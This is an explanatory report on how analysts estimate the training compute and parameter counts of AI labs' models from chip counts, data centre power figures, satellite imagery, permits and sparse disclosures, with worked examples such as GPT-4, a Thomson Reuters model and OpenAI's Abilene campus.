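# Estimating the scale of rival labs' AI models from public hardware announcements and cloud deals

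## What is a model's scale, and why do outsiders have to estimate it?

Companies that build large AI models publicise their hardware but say little about the size of the models. When a company announces, for example, that it is running a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its competitors, investors and regulators want to know how large its next model will be. They have to estimate this from public material such as data centre plans, electricity figures, cloud contracts, company accounts and occasional remarks from executives. The estimate takes several steps, and for a secretive company it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

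Scale is hard to estimate partly because the word can refer to three quantities: the computing power available to a company, the amount of computing it uses for a single model, and the number of parameters in that model. A cluster announcement gives direct evidence only of the first.

### Parameters, tokens, operations and chips

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with a fixed recipe for combining them. It reads and writes text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and the program adjusts the parameters further using feedback on those answers. Kaplan (2026),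 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Inference is running the finished model, whether for customers or inside the company.

All of this is arithmetic, which analysts count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, including RL. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. FLOP and FLOP/s differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but people often confuse them because the abbreviations are similar.

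Accelerator chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A cluster is a group of such chips, often many thousands, with connections fast enough for them to work on one job. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of one H100. Chip counts can be ambiguous because each of Nvidia's GB200 units holds two processors, so a headline about "100,000 chips" could mean 100,000 units or 50,000. Vladimir Nesov, who writes estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, treats 100,000 GB200 units as 500,000 H100s.

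Nesov also uses the rule of thumb that one H100, running at 40% of its peak, performs about 10^21 operations (FLOP) in a month. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore perform about 10^26 FLOP a month. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, took 3.14×10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the cluster could repeat that work in a little over two hours. The hardware limits how fast a company can train, but it does not determine how long the company will train, how many of the chips it will use, or what sort of model it will build.

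### Three meanings of "scale"

A "ten times larger" model may have ten times the training compute or ten times the parameters, and a model that is larger by one measure can be smaller by the other. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper, tabulates the published figures for the main models of the time. Four of those models show the problem.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
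|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14×10^23 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54×10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46×10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63×10^23 |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla, all from Google and its lab DeepMind, used almost the same training compute, although Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla. Training compute grows with both parameters and tokens (roughly six operations per parameter per token), so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a small one on more. An outsider who knew only a model's training compute therefore couldn't tell whether it was the size of Gopher or Chinchilla.

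A model's parameter count can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. The two are equal in a dense model such as GPT-3, where every parameter helps process every token. Many later models are sparse, meaning they divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Total parameters then determine how much memory the model needs, while active parameters determine most of the arithmetic. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and assumed eight total parameters for each active one, or about 3.6 trillion in total. A news story could report either number as the model's "size".

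### How disclosure shrank

Outsiders did not have to estimate the scale of GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the parameters, tokens and total compute for the model and seven smaller versions, and showed step by step how they calculated the compute. They noted that they had left out an operation called attention, which typically adds less than 10%. Google was about as open about PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and took 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute.

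In March 2023, OpenAI broke with earlier practice by withholding GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One graph in the report plots the performance of GPT-4 and a series of smaller models against training compute, but on a scale where GPT-4's own compute equals 1. Readers can see that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute, but they can't work out how much compute any of the runs used. On the day of the release, the trade publication DatacenterDynamics turned instead to Microsoft's description of the cloud hardware on which OpenAI trains. Outsiders have since taken much the same approach. For instance, the LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4's pretraining used about 24,000 of Nvidia's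 older A100 chips and 2×10^25 FLOP.

Other developers followed OpenAI in disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, nine of them about compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine compute criteria, and Google met one. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run, which produces the released model after earlier experiments. AI21 Labs published a figure of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. The companies were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute, which are the ones people most want to measure.

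Even developers who release their models for download disclose training details unevenly. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. In 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The score of the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell from 6 points to 3 over six releases. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. That criterion is strict, and some reports failed it despite giving chip-hours or a compute budget, because they didn't give enough detail on the method or the training stage.

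Anyone who downloads one of these models can count its parameters, and 37 of the 41 entries include the size of the training data, so a reader can usually calculate the missing pretraining compute by multiplication. Outsiders have neither number for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the study did not cover.

In late 2026 the leading labs did release some new data, though not of the kind that settles a model's size. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Better methods lower it just as more compute does, so an outsider cannot simply read it back into FLOP. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, the same day that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of its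 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. (Both men had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, when such numbers went into an appendix.)

Labs say they usually keep quiet for competitive reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). McCandlish also conceded that disclosure brings a competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

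### Who makes the estimates

The most systematic public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of notable models. Epoch records the developer's compute figure if one has been published. Otherwise, its staff count the operations from the model's design and data, or, if they can't, estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time. If neither method is possible, they infer compute from the model's test scores. Each entry has a confidence label. Epoch is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its figure for entries labelled "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative".

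Epoch labels its entry for GPT-4, one of the most closely studied models ever released, "Speculative" because it had only secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. That label means a factor of 31 either way, which puts the compute estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP in a range from about 6×10^23, twice GPT-3's total, to about 6×10^26. The label reflects whichever of compute, parameters and data size is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than that range implies.

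SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter on chips and data centres, works from the supply side. In an article on GPT-4, it argued that running the model for users costs several times more than training it, and that OpenAI had chosen a sparse design for that reason. Forum analysts such as Nesov combine such material with published prices and hardware specifications. Nesov took SemiAnalysis's figure of 24 to 27 kilowatts for every 32 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips and concluded that 200,000 chips need about 150 megawatts. The forum analysts' estimates can change quickly. Before McCandlish's statement, Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at 650 billion active parameters and the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. The revised guess is 450 billion and 25,000. Because the estimators borrow so much from one another, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would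 be.

Investors want to know a model's scale because computing is expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Governments need estimates because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP, and Epoch AI has projected how many models will exceed such thresholds. Labs also have to estimate the scale of their rivals' models. McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, though the company believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. A lab can, however, check its estimation method against its own figures.

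### From an announcement to a model

An estimate that starts from hardware has to pass along a chain:

announcement → working chips → chips available to the lab → chips used for one run → training compute → parameters

An announcement usually describes a site at its full planned size, but the chips arrive and come online in stages, so estimates of capacity depend heavily on dates. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened. A seven-month error in the start date of a record-sized site may therefore lead to a twofold error in comparing its capacity with that of its rivals.

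Working chips may serve somebody else, because cloud companies rent the same sites to many customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Many of the chips a lab does control run inference, and others run experiments or generate training data. Companies decide how many of the remaining chips to use for a single training run, and they rarely publish that number.

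To estimate training compute from those chips, an analyst needs the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. To then estimate parameters from training compute, the analyst has to guess how many tokens the model was trained on and how sparse it is. Gopher and Chinchilla show how much the token count alone can change the estimate.

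The errors in each step multiply. Suppose each of the five steps could be off by a factor of two. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the final estimate would be off by a factor of 32. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be closer to a factor of five.

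## How does a count of chips become an estimate of training compute?

To get from chips to training compute, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × training time (seconds)

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as one of two that companies may use to work out their own training compute. The peak speed, taken from the manufacturer's data sheet, is how fast the chip would run if it never had to wait. Utilisation corrects for the time chips spend waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips, or for earlier calculations to finish.

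An outsider doesn't need to know the number of chips and the training time separately, because only their product matters. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the training time was often unclear from public information, but that they could more often estimate the total chip-hours. A single remark can supply that total, as when OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an early image model, for "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the methods behind its database, converts this to 8.1×10^21 FLOP by assuming 16-bit numbers (a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s on that chip) and 30% utilisation.

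### Counting operations instead

The other formula ignores the hardware and starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. To predict the next token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass. The training program then works back through the model, layer by layer, to find out how to adjust the parameters. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs before it can move on to the layer below. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP and the total is 6. (Some software counts a multiplication and an addition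 together as one operation, so anyone who copies its output can be wrong by a factor of two.)

The formula works well for ordinary pretraining. For GPT-3, it gives a total within 1% of OpenAI's published figure. Its main omission is part of the attention operation, which relates the tokens in a text to one another and takes more compute as texts get longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%, even though about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

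The usual figure of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token is less reliable for reinforcement learning. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If a developer generates ten equally long answers for every one it trains on, each token used for training takes about 6 + (10 × 2) = 26 FLOP per active parameter. An analyst who applied the usual 6 to those tokens would miss more than three quarters of the compute.

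Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because an estimate from hardware usually requires an assumption about utilisation. Outsiders can't count operations for the leading labs' closed models, so they estimate from hardware. Erben and colleagues report that, where both methods are possible, the estimates typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

One of the European Commission's own examples appears to be worse than that. "Model H", an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5×10^23 FLOP. For the counting formula to give the same answer, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's list. It seems more likely that the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or that the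 370,000 hours included work other than training this model.

### What could a cluster of 100,000 H100s train?

Suppose that a lab announces a cluster of 100,000 H100s and says nothing else. With numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the lab uses the whole cluster for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the result is:

100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.40 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.4×10^26 FLOP

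If the lab instead uses half of the chips at 30% utilisation and stops after 60 days, training compute falls to about 8×10^25 FLOP. If it uses the whole cluster for 120 days at 50% utilisation and trains in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the chips' peak speed, training compute is about 10^27 FLOP. The announcement is compatible with both estimates, which differ by a factor of 13. The smaller run would use less than 10^26 FLOP, like most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and the larger would use more than ten times as much as any of those models.

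Changing one input at a time shows where the spread comes from.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate: all chips, 100 days, 40%, BF16 | 3.4×10^26 | 1 |
| Half the chips | 1.7×10^26 | 0.5 |
| 60 days | 2.1×10^26 | 0.6 |
| 120 days | 4.1×10^26 | 1.2 |
| 30% utilisation | 2.6×10^26 | 0.75 |
| 50% utilisation | 4.3×10^26 | 1.25 |
| FP8, at 40% of the higher peak | 6.8×10^26 | 2 |

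The number of chips and the number format can each change the first estimate by a factor of two. Duration can also change it by a factor of two over its full range of 60 to 120 days, and utilisation can change it by a factor of 1.7. In real cases, the number of chips is probably the largest source of error of the four. Runs that last a year or reach 90% utilisation would be extraordinary, but a lab could easily train a model on a tenth of its fleet, which would make an estimate based on the whole fleet ten times too high.

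### Does an 8-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

Halving the number of bits used to represent each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The same 100,000 chips, running for the same 100 days at 40% of peak, therefore perform 3.4×10^26 operations in 16-bit BF16 or 6.8×10^26 in 8-bit FP8. Whether the FP8 run used twice as much compute is debatable, since both runs used the same number of chip-days.

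If a chip performs twice as many operations a day in a shorter number format, Epoch counts twice as much compute. Its database doesn't adjust for number format, and the European Commission likewise tells companies to count all operations equally. The best argument for this comes from Erben and colleagues, who say that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If shorter numbers lose so little, the number of operations is a better guide than chip-days to what the model gained from training. Equal counting also keeps the two formulas consistent, because six times parameters times tokens gives the same result in any format.

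This is less clear for much shorter numbers. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with operations on 1-bit numbers that use very little energy, and suggest that for large models of this kind the 6 in the counting formula could fall to about 0.16. They base this figure on energy use. A multiplication and an addition take 7.66 picojoules in a standard 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet, about 38 times less, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16. Energy is a reasonable measure of the hardware's work, but weighting operations by it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule. The leading labs' models are not known to work this way, so for now the dispute is mostly about a factor of two.

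Labs don't always tell outsiders which format they used. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators assume the shortest format when a chip is running jobs in several at once. They accept that this may overstate the total, because a regulator would rather catch too many models than too few. A competitor has no such reason to err upwards, and an analyst who made the same assumption would tend to overestimate the training compute of rivals' models.

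It is also easy to pair a utilization rate with the wrong peak speed. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second is running at 40% of its BF16 peak, or 20% of its FP8 peak. Either pair gives the right answer, but multiplying the 40% from a report on BF16 training by the FP8 peak gives double the true figure. The same mistake can happen with the speeds that Nvidia's data sheets list for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half of the numbers. Epoch AI warns that these speeds apply only to inference.

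### How long do runs last, and how hard do the chips work?

Erben and colleagues estimate that leading models now take two to four months to train, and think it unlikely that runs will ever exceed a year. Llama 3.1 405B fits this range. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about 68 days to perform 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Runs used to be shorter. Epoch AI looked at models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared, starting in 2018, and estimated how fast each input had grown per year:

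| Input | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | about a third |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | about a quarter |

Training compute grew 4.17-fold per year. Multiplying the growth in the three inputs gives only about 3.6-fold, a difference Epoch attributes to gaps in the data, since developers disclosed different inputs for different models. (The shares compare logarithms because the inputs multiply.) A competitor who counted chips but ignored their speed and the length of the runs would have missed more than half of the growth. Training time can't keep growing at this rate. A three-month run that lengthened by 1.53 times a year would last a year after a little more than three years. If Erben and colleagues are right about the limit, future growth has to come mainly from more chips and faster ones, both of which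 are easier for outsiders to see.

Utilisation has grown much more slowly. Among the 22 models for which Epoch had figures, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 per year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so there may have been no trend. Epoch gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Epoch's older article cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

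Newer chips don't guarantee higher utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, which reached 21% utilisation when running steadily, and only after the developers had optimised the training code. The average was 18%, because the system needed time to warm up after each restart. An analyst who assumed 40% would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 2.2. Hardware failures don't always reduce utilisation much, however. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%.

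Some developers don't know their own utilisation. *It's All Training* (2026), which trains small models on synthetic text, did not track it for every job, so it assumed 20% to convert 6,145 hours of H100 time into 4.4×10^21 FLOP.

Published utilisation figures can also measure different things. Researchers usually count only the operations that the model's design requires and divide by the chip's peak. To save memory, however, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* follows the usual practice and leaves this extra work out of utilisation. A monitoring tool that records how often a chip is busy will therefore show a much higher percentage than the one that belongs in the formula.

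In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model may have to wait while other chips generate answers. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, reports a utilisation figure that includes this waiting time but covers only the training chips. The figure is sensible for judging how well those chips perform, but applying it to every chip in the cluster would be a mistake because it doesn't measure how hard the others worked.

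### Why does GPT-4 get Epoch's widest margin of error?

Epoch's confidence grade for an estimate (within a factor of 3, 10 or 31) depends on what the analyst had to assume.

Epoch grades an estimate "Confident" if the developer has published the type and number of chips, the training time, the number format and the utilisation. The grade stays "Confident" if only the utilisation is missing, because the typical range of 30–50% keeps the error below a factor of two. MedBERT, a small medical model, gets the middle grade, "Likely". Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week, but did not report the number format or whether they had used the chip's faster circuits for matrix multiplication. Those two unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four. An estimate is typically "Speculative" when the developer has published neither the hardware nor the training time, and Epoch has to use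 credible ranges for both.

GPT-4 belongs in the last group. Erben and colleagues repeat a 2023 report by Patel and Wong that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. At 35% utilisation, 25,000 of them would take about 85 days to perform 2×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate for the model. So Epoch's estimate is at least consistent with a training run of ordinary length.

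If the chip count is right, the margin of error should be far smaller than a factor of 31. A 60-day run at 20% utilisation would give 8×10^24 FLOP, and a 120-day run at 60% would give 5×10^25, so even fairly extreme assumptions give results within a factor of about 2.5 of Epoch's figure. The grade allows a wider margin because OpenAI has not confirmed the chip count or the training time, and because the same grade also covers parameters and data.

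Other estimates for GPT-4 don't add much confidence. Cottier and colleagues calculated that its training hardware cost $800 million to buy, and that the final training run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy. These calculations start from the number of chips and the chip-hours, so if the reports about the hardware are wrong, the dollar figures are too.

### A run with published hardware

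Few developers publish every input to the hardware formula. Thomson Reuters, an information company, did so in August 2026 for Thomson-1.0-Large, which it made by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips, seconds and utilisation for each stage of the work, and uses 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s as the BF16 peak of Nvidia's B200.

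| Stage | B200 chips | Days | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5×10^23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4×10^21 |
| RL, first stage | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8×10^22 |
| RL, second stage | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4×10^23 |
| Scoring answers during RL | 32 | 8.4 | 35–56% | 2.6×10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.6×10^23 |

The total leaves out the compute Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen model. Epoch's database includes any base model's pretraining in total training compute, so its entry for the model built on Qwen would be larger.

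Chen and colleagues mention that they never had more than 368 B200s and that the final training took three weeks. An outsider who knew only those two facts and assumed the usual 40% utilisation would get 6.0×10^23 FLOP from the hardware formula, only 30% above the published total. The estimate is this close partly by luck, because it has two errors that nearly cancel. It overstates the chip-hours, since the team used fewer than half of what 368 chips could supply in three weeks, and it understates utilisation, which averages 65% in the team's calculation.

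The published total has a problem of its own, which is the 85% utilisation for continued pretraining. That is far above the 20–60% that other developers achieve. Chen and colleagues measured it on a smaller sibling of the model and applied it to the large one. The counting formula provides a check, since they also report a budget of 200 billion tokens for this stage:

6 × 17 billion × 200 billion ≈ 2.0×10^22 FLOP

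This is about a twelfth of the 2.5×10^23 in the table. The two would agree only if utilisation had been about 7%. Attention can't explain the gap, because the training texts were only 8,192 tokens long, and at about that length the simple formula was accurate to within 6% for Llama 3.1. My best guess is that the definitions differ, and the 85% is the share of time the chips were busy. Chen and colleagues name the counting formula as an independent check but don't give its result.

 

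Using the counted figure for continued pretraining and leaving the other stages unchanged would halve the total to about 2.3×10^23 FLOP. The reinforcement learning stages are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues put utilisation at 35% plus or minus 16.5 percentage points for the first stage and 56% plus or minus 19 for the second, so the compute for the first stage alone could vary almost threefold. The European Commission asks companies to estimate their own training compute to within 30%, but Thomson Reuters' total may be off by a factor of two even though the company had complete records of its chips and running times.

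## What do data centre announcements and power figures show?

Companies seldom publish the chip counts used in the hardware formula. They more commonly announce electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), often for sites that are still empty land. An analyst has to estimate how much of that power was running chips on a particular date, then convert that power into a number of chips. The conversion is usually accurate to within a factor of about two, but the estimate of power in use on that date can be wrong by far more.

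### From a plan to working chips

| Stage | What exists | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | An intention, sometimes land | Press releases |
| Contracted | A signed lease or cloud agreement | Company accounts |
| Built | Finished buildings with cooling | Satellite images, building permits |
| Energised | A live electricity supply | Completed substations or turbines |
| Fully working | Installed chips that can run jobs | Moving cooling fans, statements about delivery |

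Oracle and SoftBank are building data centres for OpenAI under the $500 billion Stargate programme. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) put the programme's planned capacity at 7 GW in September 2025. It also described the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, as operational with a capacity of 5.5 GW. Abilene's full design is for about 1.2 GW, so the 5.5 GW probably covers several sites. Epoch AI now estimates that one of Abilene's eight buildings was operating at the time, with a capacity of about 2% of the planned 7 GW.

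Companies also change their plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took over a 900 MW site next door. Anyone adding up press releases could count that capacity twice, once for each company. OpenAI has also paused its British Stargate project, which The Decoder attributes to regulation and energy costs.

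Contracts are firmer than plans, but companies can sign them years before the capacity is built. By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had secured up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon, but it expected only about 1 GW of Amazon's chips to come online by the end of the year.

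A finished data centre may still be mostly switched off. James (2026) reports in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the Chinese developer Z.ai has completed a 1 GW data centre and switched on part of it. "Delivery" is also ambiguous, because a builder may mean the day it hands an empty building to the tenant, while a cloud company may mean the day its customer gets working chips.

Epoch AI estimates that a fully working data centre consumes 60–80% of its power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst starting from electricity consumption therefore needs to scale the figure up before converting it into a number of chips.

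### How analysts read a site from outside

Modern AI data centres are hard to hide. They give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, and they need backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how staff use these features to find sites in satellite images and date their construction. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs, but to count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch buys images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better.

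Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. Cleanview, which tracks projects that generate their own electricity, uses the same kind of permit to find turbine models and capacities that companies leave out of press releases. However, permits describe plans, and some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they use at their peak.

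Epoch's main method for estimating power starts from the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to match the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Epoch then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, to get facility power. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

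Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of data centres' IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Equipment specifications alone could allow errors of a factor of two. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large at the sites where it could compare, but it adjusted its cooling model to fit those sites. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because Epoch's staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

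Outsiders can check only some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to companies rather than publishing it, while Epoch publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the satellite images. Their forecasts sometimes differ. Epoch expected Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

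Epoch's database also misses many sites. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Adding up a lab's listed sites will therefore usually give too low a total.

### Abilene, from cleared land to eight buildings

The Abilene campus is a good test of these methods because its owners have occasionally said how much of it was running. Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The dates and estimates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

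| Date | Event | Working IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks of chips | 0 | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 works | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 works | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 work | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | Oracle reports six buildings delivered | 618 MW | 764,000 |
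| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 work (estimate) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

Crusoe had disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, which gives roughly 127,000 H100e per building. Power was less certain. Epoch estimated facility power from six sources, including gas turbines, substations and cooling units, and got figures from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW, which is 1.4 times the 103 MW of IT power. The same campus can therefore be described as 1.2 GW by facility power or 0.8 GW by IT power.

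The dates were harder to establish. Crusoe announced at the end of September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was "live". Epoch counted only Building 1, because images still showed trucks and construction equipment around Building 2, and a regulatory filing listed 24 December as the end date for work on its data halls.

Epoch was less cautious the following spring. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a satellite image from 24 March 2026, and Epoch's report of 17 April counted four working buildings with half a million H100e. Five days later, Oracle said 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch has since moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, which means its April figure was about double what it should have been. A satellite image can show that a building's roof and cooling are finished, but not whether anyone has installed the servers inside.

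Epoch AI's database later erred in the other direction, and for several weeks its figure was a third too low. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, but according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the entry stayed at 509,000 H100e until 28 October. The current figure of about a million H100e is partly a projection. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked seven months before its expected start, so Epoch assumed Building 8 would start seven months later. Oracle has not given a date for the last two buildings.

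Abilene's planned size hardly changed between September 2025 and November 2026, while its estimated working compute grew eightfold.

Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI) built its first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster. The first 100,000 chips were working in September 2024, and xAI's *Our gigafactory* claims the company then doubled the site in 92 days. If those 92 days began in September, the second 100,000 chips would have been working by early December. Epoch dates them to February 2025 and assumes that between 40% and 95% of them were online at the end of 2024.

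### From gigawatts to chips

Once an analyst knows how much power is working, the number of chips follows from a division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. Epoch AI uses 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 watts for a GB200. IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as the wider network, and Epoch sets it at 1.14. If the announced figure is facility power, the analyst first has to remove cooling and other losses, typically by dividing by about 1.3, as Epoch suggests.

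One gigawatt can therefore mean several things:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Watts per chip, with overhead | 1,453 | 2,090 |
| Chips in 1 GW of IT power | 688,000 | 479,000 |
| H100e in 1 GW of IT power | 688,000 | 1,210,000 |
| H100e in 1 GW of facility power | 529,000 | 931,000 |

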